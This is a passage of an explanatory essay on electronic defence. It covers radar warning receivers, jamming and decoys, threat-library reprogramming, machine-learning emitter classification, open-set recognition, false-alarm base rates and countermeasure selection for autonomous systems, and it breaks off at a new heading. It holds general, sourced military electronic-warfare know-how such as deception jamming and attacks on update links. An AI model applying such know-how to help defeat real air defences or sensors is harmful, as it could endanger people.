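# Autonomous electronic defence: how removing the operator changes the response cycle, the threats and accountability

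## What electronic defence is and how people have operated it

Electronic defence protects aircraft, ships, vehicles and troops by sensing hostile radio and radar signals and disrupting the weapons and sensors that depend on them. It is one part of electronic warfare, which also includes eavesdropping on an enemy's transmissions and jamming them to help an attack. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) paper by Jack Watling and Noah Sylvia, describes the aim as disrupting the enemy's "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. For most of the field's history, people identified the signals, chose the responses and updated the equipment afterwards. Software now does more of this work, and some newer systems learn from the signals they receive. The effect of reducing the operator's role on speed, exposure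 to attack and accountability for mistakes depends a good deal on what the operator was doing before.

### An aircraft under a tracking radar

A surface-to-air missile battery's radar sends out pulses of radio energy, and a little of that energy bounces off a fighter within range and returns. The delay gives the fighter's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. While searching, the radar sweeps its beam across the aircraft now and then, but to guide a missile it has to keep the beam on the aircraft. The crew most needs to know about that change. The fighter's radar warning receiver, a set of antennas around the airframe connected to a processor, picks up the pulses. The pilot hears a tone and sees a symbol showing the radar's type and direction.

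The crew can now use a countermeasure: jamming, a deceptive signal or a decoy. Noise jamming, the crudest method, uses a transmitter on the aircraft to flood the radar's receiver with energy that hides the returning echo. For deception, Microwave Journal describes jammers that send back a slightly altered version of the echo, so that the radar follows a target on a false course, and others that digitise the incoming pulse and transmit enough copies to fill the screen with false aircraft. Decoys are physical objects, such as clouds of radar-reflecting chaff, a lure on a cable behind the aircraft, or flares against heat-seeking missiles. None of these has to work for long, because a few seconds without an accurate range may be enough to spoil the missile's guidance.

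Noise alone often fails because the radar's echo makes a round trip and weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the jamming travels one way and weakens with the square. The ratio of jamming to echo therefore falls with the square of the distance as the aircraft closes in, so halving the distance removes three-quarters of the jammer's advantage. At some point the radar "burns through" the noise and detects the aircraft. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the same institute, explains in *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (2025) that a fighter also has little antenna area, power or cooling to spare, and is unlikely to beat a large Russian or Chinese ground radar by noise. Its jamming has to fit the way that particular radar transmits, so the crew or the equipment must know which radar it is.

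Unlike electronic defence, which deals with pulses of electromagnetic energy, computer network defence deals with hostile code. Software is also taking over parts of network defence, but it works with different data and counters different attacks.

### The cycle in the cockpit

An operator-run response goes through six steps: receive, match, warn, choose, release and record.

The receiver measures each pulse's frequency and duration, and the rate at which pulses repeat. Pulses from several emitters (anything that sends out a radio or radar signal) arrive mixed together, and the processor sorts them into separate streams. It then compares each stream with the threat library, a stored list of known signals and the programmed response to each. The US Air Force keeps this library in what it calls a mission data file.

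Skilled operators once did the matching that computers now do. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes how they analysed signals themselves and searched lookup tables, which it calls a "memory game". This worked because a radar's hardware determined its signal. Chain Home, the British network that became the first operational military radar in 1938, was hardwired to send 25 pulses a second, and for decades afterwards operators could identify a radar from its signal. Early receivers recorded a handful of measurements per signal, while modern ones may record hundreds. The method is still the same and has the same limit, because a library cannot represent a threat or a response outside the range its designers built it for.

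Once there is a match, the crew gets the warning and decides whether to act. One system they may use is the ALE-47, which dispenses chaff and flares from US and allied aircraft. *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a brochure from Symetrics Industries, one of its makers, describes manual operation as the crew judging the need, selecting a preprogrammed response and consenting to its release. Even in this mode, the crew chooses among responses that someone else programmed on the ground, each of which fixes the type and number of decoys, their pattern and their timing.

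The last step of the cycle is recording. A US Navy teaching text on the Federation of American Scientists' site lists it among the purposes of a warning receiver, alongside early warning and identification, because engineers use the recordings to develop countermeasures. The most useful recordings an aircraft can bring back are of signals with only a partial match or none. Quite often, aircraft bring back no recordings. Vedula and colleagues found that some aircraft had no recording equipment, others had no storage, and some contracts left the data with the manufacturer.

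### The cycle on the ground

Reprogramming, which happens outside the cockpit, is a much slower cycle of updating the threat library and its responses after analysts have collected and studied new signals. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, an article from the US Air Force's reprogramming unit, gives the official sequence: detect a change, analyse its effect, reprogram the files and field them. Vedula and colleagues divided the work into smaller parts and asked the specialists in charge of each part how long it took.

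| Step | Emergency update | Typical | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Real time if automatic, otherwise 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Assemble intelligence on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write a threat library update | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Rewrite the aircraft's code | 6 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 3 years (F-16) |
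| Test | 9 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 12 months (F-35), 24 months (F-16) |
| Load onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

These times are estimates from interviews in 2020 and 2021, not measurements. Long testing times seem to apply mostly to changes in the aircraft's code, since RAND's specialists estimated that testing and certifying a library update takes hours. For the whole process, they estimated weeks or months in the best case, a non-routine library update against one known threat, and nearly two years for a code update.

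People spend most of that time on necessary work. Analysts work out what an odd signal is and which emitter it came from. Engineers simulate the threat and fly tests, and an update that fails is sent back. Before loading the result, maintainers remove equipment that could start a fire. Automating one step mainly lengthens the queue at the next, and experts told the RAND team that basic automation of the existing process might make it ten times faster at most. Programmers under pressure also write workarounds into the library to make the aircraft behave correctly until a proper code change arrives, but these can then interfere with that change.

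The US Air Force has since sped up reprogramming. Its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which reprograms these systems, used to update F-15s and B-52s every quarter, then set itself a target of three hours. In June 2024, Breaking Defense reported that more than half of the wing's 70-odd systems met the target in an exercise. The three hours began when the wing received intelligence on a new threat, so they excluded collection and early analysis, which are some of the least predictable stages in the table. Three months later, a new commander, Col. Larry Fenner, still described three hours as something he wanted (DefenseScoop, 2024). That December, *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that he was looking for automation tools at a trade show and quoted him as saying he was "not sold yet".

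Some of the delay has come from contracting. DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026) reports that US Navy engineers can change the responses of a jamming pod called Angry Kitten in days, because its design lets government staff program it without waiting months for a contract change. Reprogrammers can also save time on checking. Aronson describes a wartime process in which they use a risk matrix to tell commanders how much risk a hurried file carries, and the commanders decide whether to accept it. In peacetime, people still do the checking. DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026) describes a general watching staff validate and verify mission data files when he visited the wing in March 2026.

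### Why both cycles came under strain

A threat library is useful only if a radar still transmits roughly as it did when somebody last recorded it. That was a safe assumption when changing the signal meant swapping circuit boards. A software-defined radar sets its signal in code, so it can switch signals within seconds, or from one pulse to the next, including to signals that nobody has recorded. Bronk reports that Russian and Chinese forces regularly reprogram most of their notable ground and naval radars through a USB connection. His evidence is conversations with Ukrainian technical experts and US specialists in attacking air defences. Outsiders cannot check these conversations, but his claim fits what happened to the F-35s that flew along NATO's eastern border in early 2022.

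Those F-35s came from the US Air Force's 388th Fighter Wing and carried, in Bronk's judgement, the most capable signal-detection suite of any NATO fighter there. They did not always identify Russian air defences. The wing's commander described an SA-20, a long-range missile system, that his jet failed to identify even though intelligence had already confirmed its location. The system was probably using a "war reserve mode", a signal pattern that the Russians had avoided transmitting in peacetime. Nobody was in danger, because the crews knew from other sources what was there, and analysts could use the jets' recordings to link the new signal to a known site. Pilots facing a mobile battery in wartime might have had neither the prior intelligence nor a known site to link the signal to.

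The spectrum is also getting more crowded. The Hudson Institute expects military access to tighten as 5G, Wi-Fi and wireless sensors in vehicles and consumer products take up more of it. Vedula and colleagues describe a harder version of the problem, in which some radars use or imitate the digital modulation of commercial communications and a receiver has trouble telling them from a phone network.

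Cheap drones and commercial electronics have also spread the work of electronic warfare very widely on the ground. Fenner said in Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) that adversaries were using low-cost, expendable systems to blunt far more expensive ones, in the Middle East as well as in Ukraine. Watling and Sylvia note that in Ukraine individual companies, units of a hundred or so soldiers, now have electronic warfare equipment, and they want the British Army to field roughly one programmable radio for it per platoon. There will not be a specialist for each radio. Ukraine is also the best evidence that a human-run cycle can be quick. Bronk says that specialists attached to low-level units regularly reprogram drones and jammers near the front, and he credits them with broadly keeping pace with Russian changes.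 The American cycle is slow partly because the person who meets the signal is far from the person who can do something about it.

### From adaptive systems to updates within minutes

In 2016 the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, an independent panel, completed a study called "Responding to Uncertain or Adaptive Threats in Electronic Warfare". At a Pentagon briefing that December, the board's chair, Werner Dahm, said that people used "adaptive" and "cognitive" almost interchangeably (C4ISRNET, 2016). An adaptive system adjusts within a range that its designers foresaw, for instance by recognising a known radar whose signal has drifted because of a damaged antenna. A cognitive system assesses signals, chooses responses and learns from the results, including for signals that are not in its library of known signals. Dahm thought simple adaptation brought surprising benefits and was achievable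 on the Air Force's timescales, but he did not think an adaptive system could quickly interpret something new.

In a 2023 RAND report, Vedula and colleagues based the required update speed on how fast the enemy's emitters change and how soon the information is needed. An update cycle of a year or more is enough for peacetime study of old radars that rarely change. Peacetime study of radars that can vary their signals requires updates within weeks to months, and a mission against simpler threats requires them within hours or days. Aircraft tracking an advanced, adaptive air defence need updates in real time or within a few minutes. The report's main conclusion, that Air Force systems must be able to reprogram within seconds to minutes, is based on this last case. As a sanity check, Vedula and colleagues note that crews can share intelligence and coordinate by other means in a few dozen minutes,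 so reprogramming should be faster than that.

The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate for the hardest of four cases, built from interviews, doctrine and scenarios for the Air Force command that commissioned it. If one accepts that case, it is hard to avoid concluding that the work has to move onto the aircraft, because no process that includes analysts on the ground and a test flight will finish in minutes. The study still favours the old process for slow-changing threats, and it stresses that learning systems must train on library data, so both approaches need the library. In June 2024 Col. Josh Koslov, then commander of the 350th Wing, thought that boxes making and executing their own decisions at the front were "still a few years away".

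### Who releases the countermeasure

Handing work to software does not settle who gives the final order. Three arrangements are possible:

- Operator-approved: the system proposes a countermeasure and waits for a person to release it.
- Operator-supervised: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Autonomous: once activated, the system identifies, selects and applies a countermeasure without further operator input.

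The ALE-47 dispenser has long offered more than one of these arrangements. In the semi-automatic mode that Symetrics Industries describes, the dispenser analyses the threat data and selects the decoys, pattern and timing, but the crew must consent to release, so the mode is operator-approved. In the fully automatic mode, the dispenser releases the decoys without crew consent. Whether this mode is operator-supervised or autonomous depends on whether anyone in the cockpit is watching with enough time to intervene.

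This equipment is widely used. Symetrics has been the US government's prime contractor for the ALE-47 decoy dispenser since 2001. *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, a page from BAE Systems, which also makes the dispenser, reports more than 4,000 installations in 30 countries. BAE, which has a commercial interest, also claims that the automatic response gives the most protection. A setting's name does not reliably show whether an operator must act. In *TM 1-1520-240-10*, a US Army manual for the Chinook helicopter, the semi-automatic setting of the ALE-47 releases decoys without operator action once a sensor detects a threat, just as the automatic setting does.

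Automatic release is decades old, but those dispensers do not learn. They follow rules that people wrote and tested beforehand, and the rules change only when somebody loads a new file. A newer step is field learning, which changes a system's model using data gathered during use. Whether a system learns is a separate choice from who releases the countermeasure, so a system could learn constantly and still wait for a pilot's consent.

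### The threat model of an operator-run defence

A threat model describes what needs protection, who may attack it, what the attackers know and can do, and where they can get in. For the operator-run aircraft, what needs protection is first the crew and the airframe, then the threat library, which must be accurate and should be secret. An enemy who read the library would learn which signals the aircraft can identify and how it will respond to each.

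Attackers now include groups with commercial drones, but the main one is still a state with modern air defences and an intelligence service. Such a state knows that the defence works from recorded signals, and it controls what can be recorded. Bronk expects radar crews to be more careful about transmitting near known intelligence-gathering aircraft than near ordinary fighters. The state can also save signals for wartime, alter them in software, hide them among civilian traffic or set out decoys.

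All of that reaches the aircraft through its antennas, but an enemy can also attack the update chain. New signals have to travel from the front to a central hub and new files have to travel back, and Breaking Defense's 2024 report warned that a capable enemy would attack those links with jamming, cyber operations and explosives. If the links are cut, a pilot over the Baltic can't use a correct library held in Florida. The crew is a third target, since enough false warnings could overload a pilot or lead him to ignore a real one.

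But the operator also makes the system harder to deceive. The F-35 pilots of 2022 could weigh a display that did not identify the SA-20 against an intelligence briefing that did. The ground cycle adds further checks. Nothing the aircraft receives in flight rewrites its library. Recordings go to analysts, then to programmers and testers, and an enemy trying to plant a false entry would have to get it past all of them and then wait, probably for weeks, until it reached an aircraft.

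## How a machine identifies a hostile signal

The F-35s that encountered the SA-20 in 2022 detected its signal but could not identify it. A system measures and sorts the pulses before it identifies a signal, and some systems then recognise the individual emitter. Each step relies only on the previous step's output, so mistakes carry forward. In an autonomous system, the final result feeds directly into the choice of countermeasure.

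### Sorting pulses by emitter

A radar north-east of an aircraft, at a bearing of 42 degrees, might transmit pulses 9 microseconds long at 9,611 MHz. The aircraft's receiver makes a short record of each pulse, called a pulse descriptor word. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, list its five standard values: time of arrival, frequency, width, direction and strength. Measurement fails when a pulse is too weak to stand out from the noise, or when two pulses overlap and the receiver records them as a single muddled one.

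Sorting takes these records, listed in order of arrival from every emitter in range, and should split them into a separate list for each emitter. This is easy when the emitters differ. *WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025) tests a sorting method on twelve radars, one of which transmits near 2,830 MHz while the other eleven are all near 9,600 MHz. Two of those eleven overlap in direction, pulse width and frequency, so a 9-microsecond pulse at 9,611 MHz from 42 degrees could have come from either.

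The classical method of sorting pulses by timing subtracts arrival times from one another and counts how often each gap occurs. A radar that pulses every 100 microseconds produces a tall peak at 100, so the processor pulls out the pulses that fit and repeats the count on the rest. The method needs a steady rhythm, but many radars deliberately cycle through several gaps (stagger) or vary the gap at random (jitter). Lost pulses also distort the count, since one missing pulse turns two gaps of 100 into one of 200, and stray pulses add gaps that belong to no emitter.

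Software-defined radars can also change the frequency and width of each pulse, which removes the other clues. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single such device could imitate several radars at once. The receiver would then report emitters that do not exist.

Agnihotri and Kaur replaced the counting of gaps with a neural network, a program whose internal weights change during training until its outputs fit a set of examples. The network gives each pulse a position in an abstract space, near other pulses from the same emitter and far from the rest, and a clustering program groups whatever lies together. Nobody has to specify beforehand how many emitters there are. Elapsed time turned out to matter a great deal. When the network received the actual arrival times and not just the order of the pulses, its F1 score rose from 0.37 to 0.87 in one comparison. (F1 counts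 both wrong inclusions and omissions, and 1 is perfect.)

The same approach did much worse on a harder test, the Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset, where the best version scored 0.58. This public dataset contains simulated pulse streams with up to 110 emitters. A stretch of 256 pulses contained about nine active emitters on average, which is crowded but plausible for a coastline in wartime. The training and test pulses came from earlier and later parts of the same ten files, so a completely new scene might well produce a lower score. Speed is also a limit, because the program handled about 15,000 pulses a second, and a single radar with a gap of 100 microseconds between pulses sends 10,000 a second.

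Sorting errors are hard to detect because the classifier receives them as ordinary data. If the sorter splits one radar's pulses between two lists, the classifier treats them as two radars, each with the wrong pulse timing. Merging the pulses of two radars into one list produces a signal that matches no real radar.

### Naming the type of emitter

Suppose the sorter has put the pulses at 9,611 MHz in one list. Classification takes that list, or the raw waveform it came from, and returns a type of emitter, ideally with a confidence level.

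A threat library identifies a radar by comparing its pulses with stored entries. Each entry gives a range for frequency, pulse width, the gap between pulses and other properties, and a list of pulses that falls inside all the ranges counts as a match. An analyst can read the entry, see why the match occurred and correct a bad value. If a signal fits no entry, that is also useful information. Radars that vary their signals are harder to match. An entry wide enough to cover everything such a radar can transmit will probably overlap other radars' entries, while a narrow entry will miss the radar whenever its signal moves outside the ranges.

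A learned classifier, usually a neural network, learns from labelled examples. It can use structure inside the pulse that the five standard values leave out. Many radars, for instance, sweep the frequency during a pulse, and others flip the phase of the wave in a coded pattern. But the network needs a lot of examples, and Karahan and Battal (2026) point out in *Deep Learning for Specific Emitter Identification in Modern Electronic Warfare* that enemy signals are difficult and costly to collect. An analyst also cannot open the network and correct one line. The engineer Karen Haigh treats the two methods as parts of a range from looking up data to fully cognitive systems, and in *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026) she advises developers to move along it in small steps.

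How well a learned classifier works depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio, which engineers state in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power, at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger, at 20 dB a hundred times stronger, and at −10 dB a tenth as strong. Cocks, Dreo and colleagues (2026), in *AIMC-Spec*, tested five networks on 30 kinds of modulation (the pattern inside a pulse) at ratios between −6 and +6 dB. The networks recognised frequency patterns more reliably than phase patterns, especially in heavy noise. They worked from images of frequency against time, in which a frequency sweep appears as a clear slanting line and a phase flip as only a faint change of texture.

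Cocks and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies, most of which reported accuracies of 90% or more at signal-to-noise ratios between −11 and 0 dB. These studies covered between 5 and 14 kinds of modulation, used different definitions and kept their data private, so nobody else could check or compare the results. One study that simulated signals arriving by several paths reported 81%. AIMC-Spec is public but also synthetic, with plain random noise as the only disturbance. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026), in *RadarML*, found that very few studies of this task used signals that had been transmitted and received. They published about two million recorded pulses to help fill the gap, though they made those in an echo-free chamber too.

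Even correctly classifying a signal's modulation may not identify the radar, because different radars can use the same modulation. The system still has to combine modulation with frequency, timing and any other data it has.

### Recognising one particular emitter

Two radars of the same model never transmit quite identically, because slight differences in their oscillators, filters and amplifiers leave a faint "fingerprint" on the signal. Specific emitter identification tries to recognise this fingerprint. It could show a defender that a missile battery seen on Monday has moved by Wednesday, or that a signal resembling a known radar's comes from another device. It could also help sort signals from two emitters whose other measurements are the same.

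White and colleagues built BladeSEI to test how well networks recognise individual transmitters from radar-like pulses. They bought twelve software-defined radios in a single batch to minimise differences between them, recorded them in an echo-free chamber, and added noise to give signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 30 dB. Their best network reached an average F1 score above 0.98 at 25 dB. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on plain pulses and 0.57 on pulses with a frequency sweep, and at 0 dB it was close to chance. Recognising an individual transmitter therefore takes a much stronger signal than many of the earlier studies used for recognising a modulation.

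Some choices made the task easier than it would be in the field. The team ran the radios at the edge of their filters' range to bring out the hardware differences. They also picked the version of each network that did best on the test pulses, which can slightly inflate scores. Above all, the training and test pulses came from the same receiver channel in the same session. The team recorded the radios again the next day, on other channels and after heating them on a 70 °C hot plate, but left testing on those recordings for later work.

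Why the receiver matters is clear from a simple model in Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*. If an emitter sends signal s, the receiver records

g(h(f(s)))

where f is the distortion from the emitter's hardware, h the effect of the path through the air, and g the distortion from the receiver's own hardware. The fingerprint is f. But a network that trains on one receiver in one place only ever sees the combination, and nothing forces it to separate f from the other two. It can score very well by learning a mixture that stops working when somebody swaps the receiver.

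### Accuracy on new receivers and new days

Pan and colleagues measured this problem with WiSig, a public set of Wi-Fi recordings. They trained networks to tell six Wi-Fi devices apart, using recordings from two to five receivers on one day, then tested them on other receivers on three later days. Ordinary training gave accuracies between 60% and 72%, depending on the receivers and the day. A method that trains the network to separate f from g gave between 65% and 82%. Guessing would give 17%, so the fingerprints survive the change of receiver and day, but even the best accuracy is far below the laboratory scores.

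A change of receiver seems to cause more of the loss than the passage of time. *Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026) also uses six devices from WiSig and tests about a week after the training recordings, but its training and test data come from the same twelve receivers, and three different networks scored between 88% and 94%. The comparison is rough because those networks also had far more training data, but it suggests that collecting training signals on many receivers would be a practical remedy. An air force with hundreds of aircraft would need to do this anyway, because no two of its receivers are identical.

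Moving from simulated to real signals can reduce accuracy even more. Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026), in *CorteXforge*, trained a network to recognise 24 kinds of communications modulation, using a standard synthetic dataset with signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 30 dB. On synthetic test signals, its accuracy averaged 61.4% across that range and exceeded 90% when the signal was strong. They then transmitted the same 24 kinds between real radios in a shielded room, over the same range of ratios, and accuracy fell to 23.2%. Stronger signals did not clearly help, so noise alone cannot explain the fall. Further training on a small share of the real recordings recovered a good deal of accuracy, and the earlier training on synthetic data helped. The shielded room blocked nearly all outside interference, which would be present on a battlefield.

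These were communications signals, and a radar classifier might lose more or less accuracy. Some published summaries also oversimplify the gap. Karahan and Battal's review states that accuracy falls from over 96% in the laboratory to about 50% in real conditions. The closest figure to 50% in its tabulated results is 55%, from a test that used signals deliberately crafted to fool the classifier. The only entry it describes as a real field experiment, on 15 classes of radio, scored 96%.

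How much accuracy is lost depends on what changed between training and use, and on how much variety the training data contained. Outsiders cannot say how well military systems perform under such changes because, as Agnihotri and Kaur note, security rules keep recordings of operational radars out of public research. A commander who hears a high accuracy figure should first ask whether the receivers, places and days in the test also appeared in the training data.

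### Letting the classifier answer "unknown"

All the classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list. If the radar at 9,611 MHz is in a war reserve mode that nobody has recorded, the correct answer is not on the list, but the classifier will still give one of the listed names.

It may also give that name with high confidence, for a reason that lies in the arithmetic. A typical network produces a raw score for each known class and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The share for class k is

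exp(score k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

With three known radars and raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first gets about 94%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same result, because only the differences between scores count. A signal that fits all three radars badly can therefore produce the same display as one that fits the first radar well. The 94% means that the first radar is the best candidate on the list, but it doesn't show whether any radar on the list is a good match for the signal.

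Open-set recognition adds a way out. A simple version appears in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which deals with drone signals. The network turns each signal into a point, and the known signals of each drone type form a cloud of points. For a new signal, the system measures the distance to each cloud, scaled by how widely that cloud spreads. It then takes the nearest cloud and compares the distance with a limit:

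limit = average distance within the cloud + 3 standard deviations

The machine gives the signal that type's name if it falls within the limit, and otherwise labels it "unknown". If the distances follow a bell curve, the limit excludes only about one in 700 genuine members of the type.

Any limit that lets a classifier reject unknown signals also makes it reject some known ones. The survey *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025) describes an experiment with signals above 0 dB in which an ordinary classifier identified 94.5% of known signals correctly but could not detect unknown ones. The open-set version detected 95.5% of the unknown signals, but its accuracy on known ones dropped to 86%. Both kinds of error are dangerous for an aircraft. If the system mistakes a new radar for a known one, it may choose the wrong countermeasure, and if it labels a known radar "unknown",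 it does not use the response that programmers prepared for that radar.

A classifier can also give no answer when a signal is too poor to judge, whether or not the signal's type is on its list. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, tested this on synthetic radar pulses at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. On one dataset, their classifier was right 86% of the time when it answered for every signal. When it left out the fifth of signals on which it was least confident, it was right on 95% of the rest. The improvement was largest in the heaviest noise. As they point out, leaving signals out does not make the classifier better at recognising pulses. The hard cases remain, so the method helps only if a person or another system can deal with them.

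Open-set limits also become less reliable when the receiver changes. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on WiSig recordings of 37 known devices and 77 unknown ones, with each method set to accept 90% of the known devices' signals. OpenMax, a widely used method, accepted 26% of unknown signals as known on the original receiver and 76% on a new one. Their own method accepted 2.6% and 4.7%, respectively.

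Yao and colleagues' method needed 20 labelled samples of every known device, recorded by the new receiver. Collecting them takes milliseconds for a Wi-Fi gadget that the owner is registering anyway. For an enemy radar, somebody has to fly each new receiver within range or trust a simulator to reproduce the signal accurately enough. Yao and colleagues also tried a stricter limit, which they set using the original receiver alone. Only 0.75% of unknown signals got past it, but it also rejects about a fifth of the known signals on the original receiver.

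### What a signal's type leaves out

Even a correct identification does not show that an emitter is hostile. The same model of air-defence radar may belong to an enemy, a neutral country or an ally that bought it years ago. It may be tracking a different aircraft, or its crew may be training. The strongest clue in the signal itself is a switch from sweeping to steady tracking, but a crew can also do that to watch an aircraft or warn it off without meaning to fire. To judge intent, a person or a program needs other facts, such as who controls the area, what the radar did an hour ago and whether the two sides are at war.

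Haigh's talk lists classification, recognition of specific emitters, anomaly detection and intent recognition as separate functions, and her design includes knowledge of the mission and the situation as well as knowledge of emitters. Some research on classifiers distinguishes less clearly between unknown and hostile signals. In *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026) propose a system that first filters out unknown signals, which they write may indicate malicious sources, and then sorts the rest into drones, civilian communications and radars. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) likewise groups "novel, spoofed, or adversarial sources" together as the signals such a detector should find.

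An unknown signal may be malicious, but it may also come from a new model of phone, a faulty transmitter or a friendly radar after a software update. Haigh calls surprise in this field "normal, not the exception", so a system that treats every surprise as an attack will often respond to harmless signals. The label "civilian" can cause the opposite error, in which a military signal passes as a civilian one. In Al-Jarrah and Alsusa's data, the label covers five kinds of modulation, including ordinary FM, which a military radio can also use. The classifier recognises only the modulation, and the designers assumed that these kinds of modulation indicate a civilian signal.

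### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system could judge hostility directly, detecting 99% of hostile signals and raising a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If an aircraft receives 10,000 signals on a patrol and 5 are hostile, the system will probably catch all 5. It will also raise about 100 false alarms from the 9,995 harmless signals, so under 5% of its roughly 105 alarms will be real.

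The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of signals that are hostile (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, f matters far more than d, as the following cases show. The numbers are illustrative, and each row assumes 10,000 signals.

| Hostile signals | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
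|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.01% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

Perfect detection hardly changes the first result, but cutting false alarms a hundredfold changes it completely, even if the system then misses one hostile signal in five. A missed signal could lead to the loss of the aircraft, so a designer cannot choose the row with the fewest false alarms on that basis alone.

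A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is hard to achieve and hard to prove. To be 95% confident of it, testers would need about 30,000 independent harmless signals without a single false alarm. White and colleagues had about 2,400 test pulses for each of their two pulse shapes, all from the same twelve radios. That was reasonable for their purpose but far too few to establish a rate this low. Requiring two checks to agree, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would give 0.01% if the checks were independent, but they rarely are. If a harbour radar is similar enough to a missile radar that the classifier confuses them once, it will probably confuse them again a second later. A different kind of sensor, such as one that detects the heat of a missile launch, would help more than repeating the same test.

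When an analyst or crew reviews the alarms, 100 false ones mostly take up their time. They can check each alarm against other information, much as the F-35 pilots did with their displays. This is slow and people make mistakes, but it allows a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate to be useful. If no one checks the alarms, the same detector triggers about twenty responses to harmless emitters for every response to a hostile one. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable in a warning system may therefore be unacceptable in an autonomous one, even with the same classifier.

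Automatic release seems to make more sense when hostile signals are common, as in the last row of the table. If 500 of the 10,000 signals are hostile, as they might be for an aircraft deep inside enemy air defences, 84% of alarms are real with the ordinary 1% rate. The same equipment is therefore much more trustworthy in heavy fighting than on a peacetime border patrol. A crew that keeps automatic release off until it enters a missile battery's range is judging the base rate, which the classifier cannot do from the pulses alone.

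## How a machine chooses and applies a countermeasure

A system that has identified the radar at 9,611 MHz and judged it a threat still has to choose a response. It can send noise or a deceptive signal, release decoys or do nothing, and most responses have settings such as power, timing and frequency. The system can make that choice in three ways. A fixed rule pairs each known threat with a response tested beforehand. A search predicts how well several responses would work and picks the one with the best prediction. A learned policy comes from trial and error, as the system comes to favour responses that have scored well. To score a response, the system needs some sign of whether it worked, and an aircraft rarely gets a clear one.

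### Fixed rules

A threat library works by fixed rules. Most deployed systems use this method, according to *Realtime electronic countermeasure assessment* (2024), a US patent. Engineers can read and test every rule before a flight. The tests also supply the evidence that a response works, so the aircraft needs none during the fight.

The patent lists the cases in which this arrangement fails. A "novel" radar matches nothing in the library, so the aircraft must withdraw, carry on unprotected or try a countermeasure proven against some other radar. An "ambiguous" radar partly matches several entries. An "unresponsive" radar matches its entry, but the stored countermeasure no longer works against it. The unresponsive radar may be the most dangerous, because the equipment still runs that countermeasure and the crew may fly on believing it protects them.

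### Searching over predicted outcomes

Suppose the classifier cannot decide between two radars and gives radar A 60% and radar B 40%. Simulations or earlier trials supply the chance that each response works against each radar. The system can then calculate

expected success = P(A) × success against A + P(B) × success against B

With illustrative numbers, the results are:

| Response | Success against A | Success against B | Expected success |
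|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive signal | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Decoy | 60% | 80% | 68% |

A fixed rule would assume the emitter is radar A, the more likely match, and send the deceptive signal. The search picks the decoy, which works tolerably well against both radars. The search accounts for the classifier's uncertainty, but it depends on the percentages being accurate. If the emitter is a third radar that nobody has recorded, the calculation will still select a countermeasure.

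Nobody can measure in advance how often every countermeasure will succeed in every environment. Haigh gives the example of a chart of nine countermeasures in several environments, where testers have measured a few combinations and a learned model estimates the rest. The number of possible settings is a bigger obstacle. She counts more than 1,000 controllable parameters in a single transceiver, and even ten parameters with ten settings each would give ten billion combinations. A search program therefore examines only a small share of them and must have a usable answer ready when time runs out.

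Designers can also set limits on the search. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (2025) computes jamming signals that leave gaps for friendly transmissions. In a test, the friendly radio link had no errors with the jammer on, and the jamming was almost as effective against the target radar as jamming that made no allowance for friendly signals. It reduced the radar's signal-to-interference ratio, measured after the radar combined 20 pulses, from about 56 dB to between −2 and −3 dB.

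The predictions remain the weak point. A program that compares thousands of candidate countermeasures tends to pick one whose success the model overestimates, because the overestimate raises its ranking. This matters more as the search widens, and the method is used because it allows a wide search.

### A policy learned by trial

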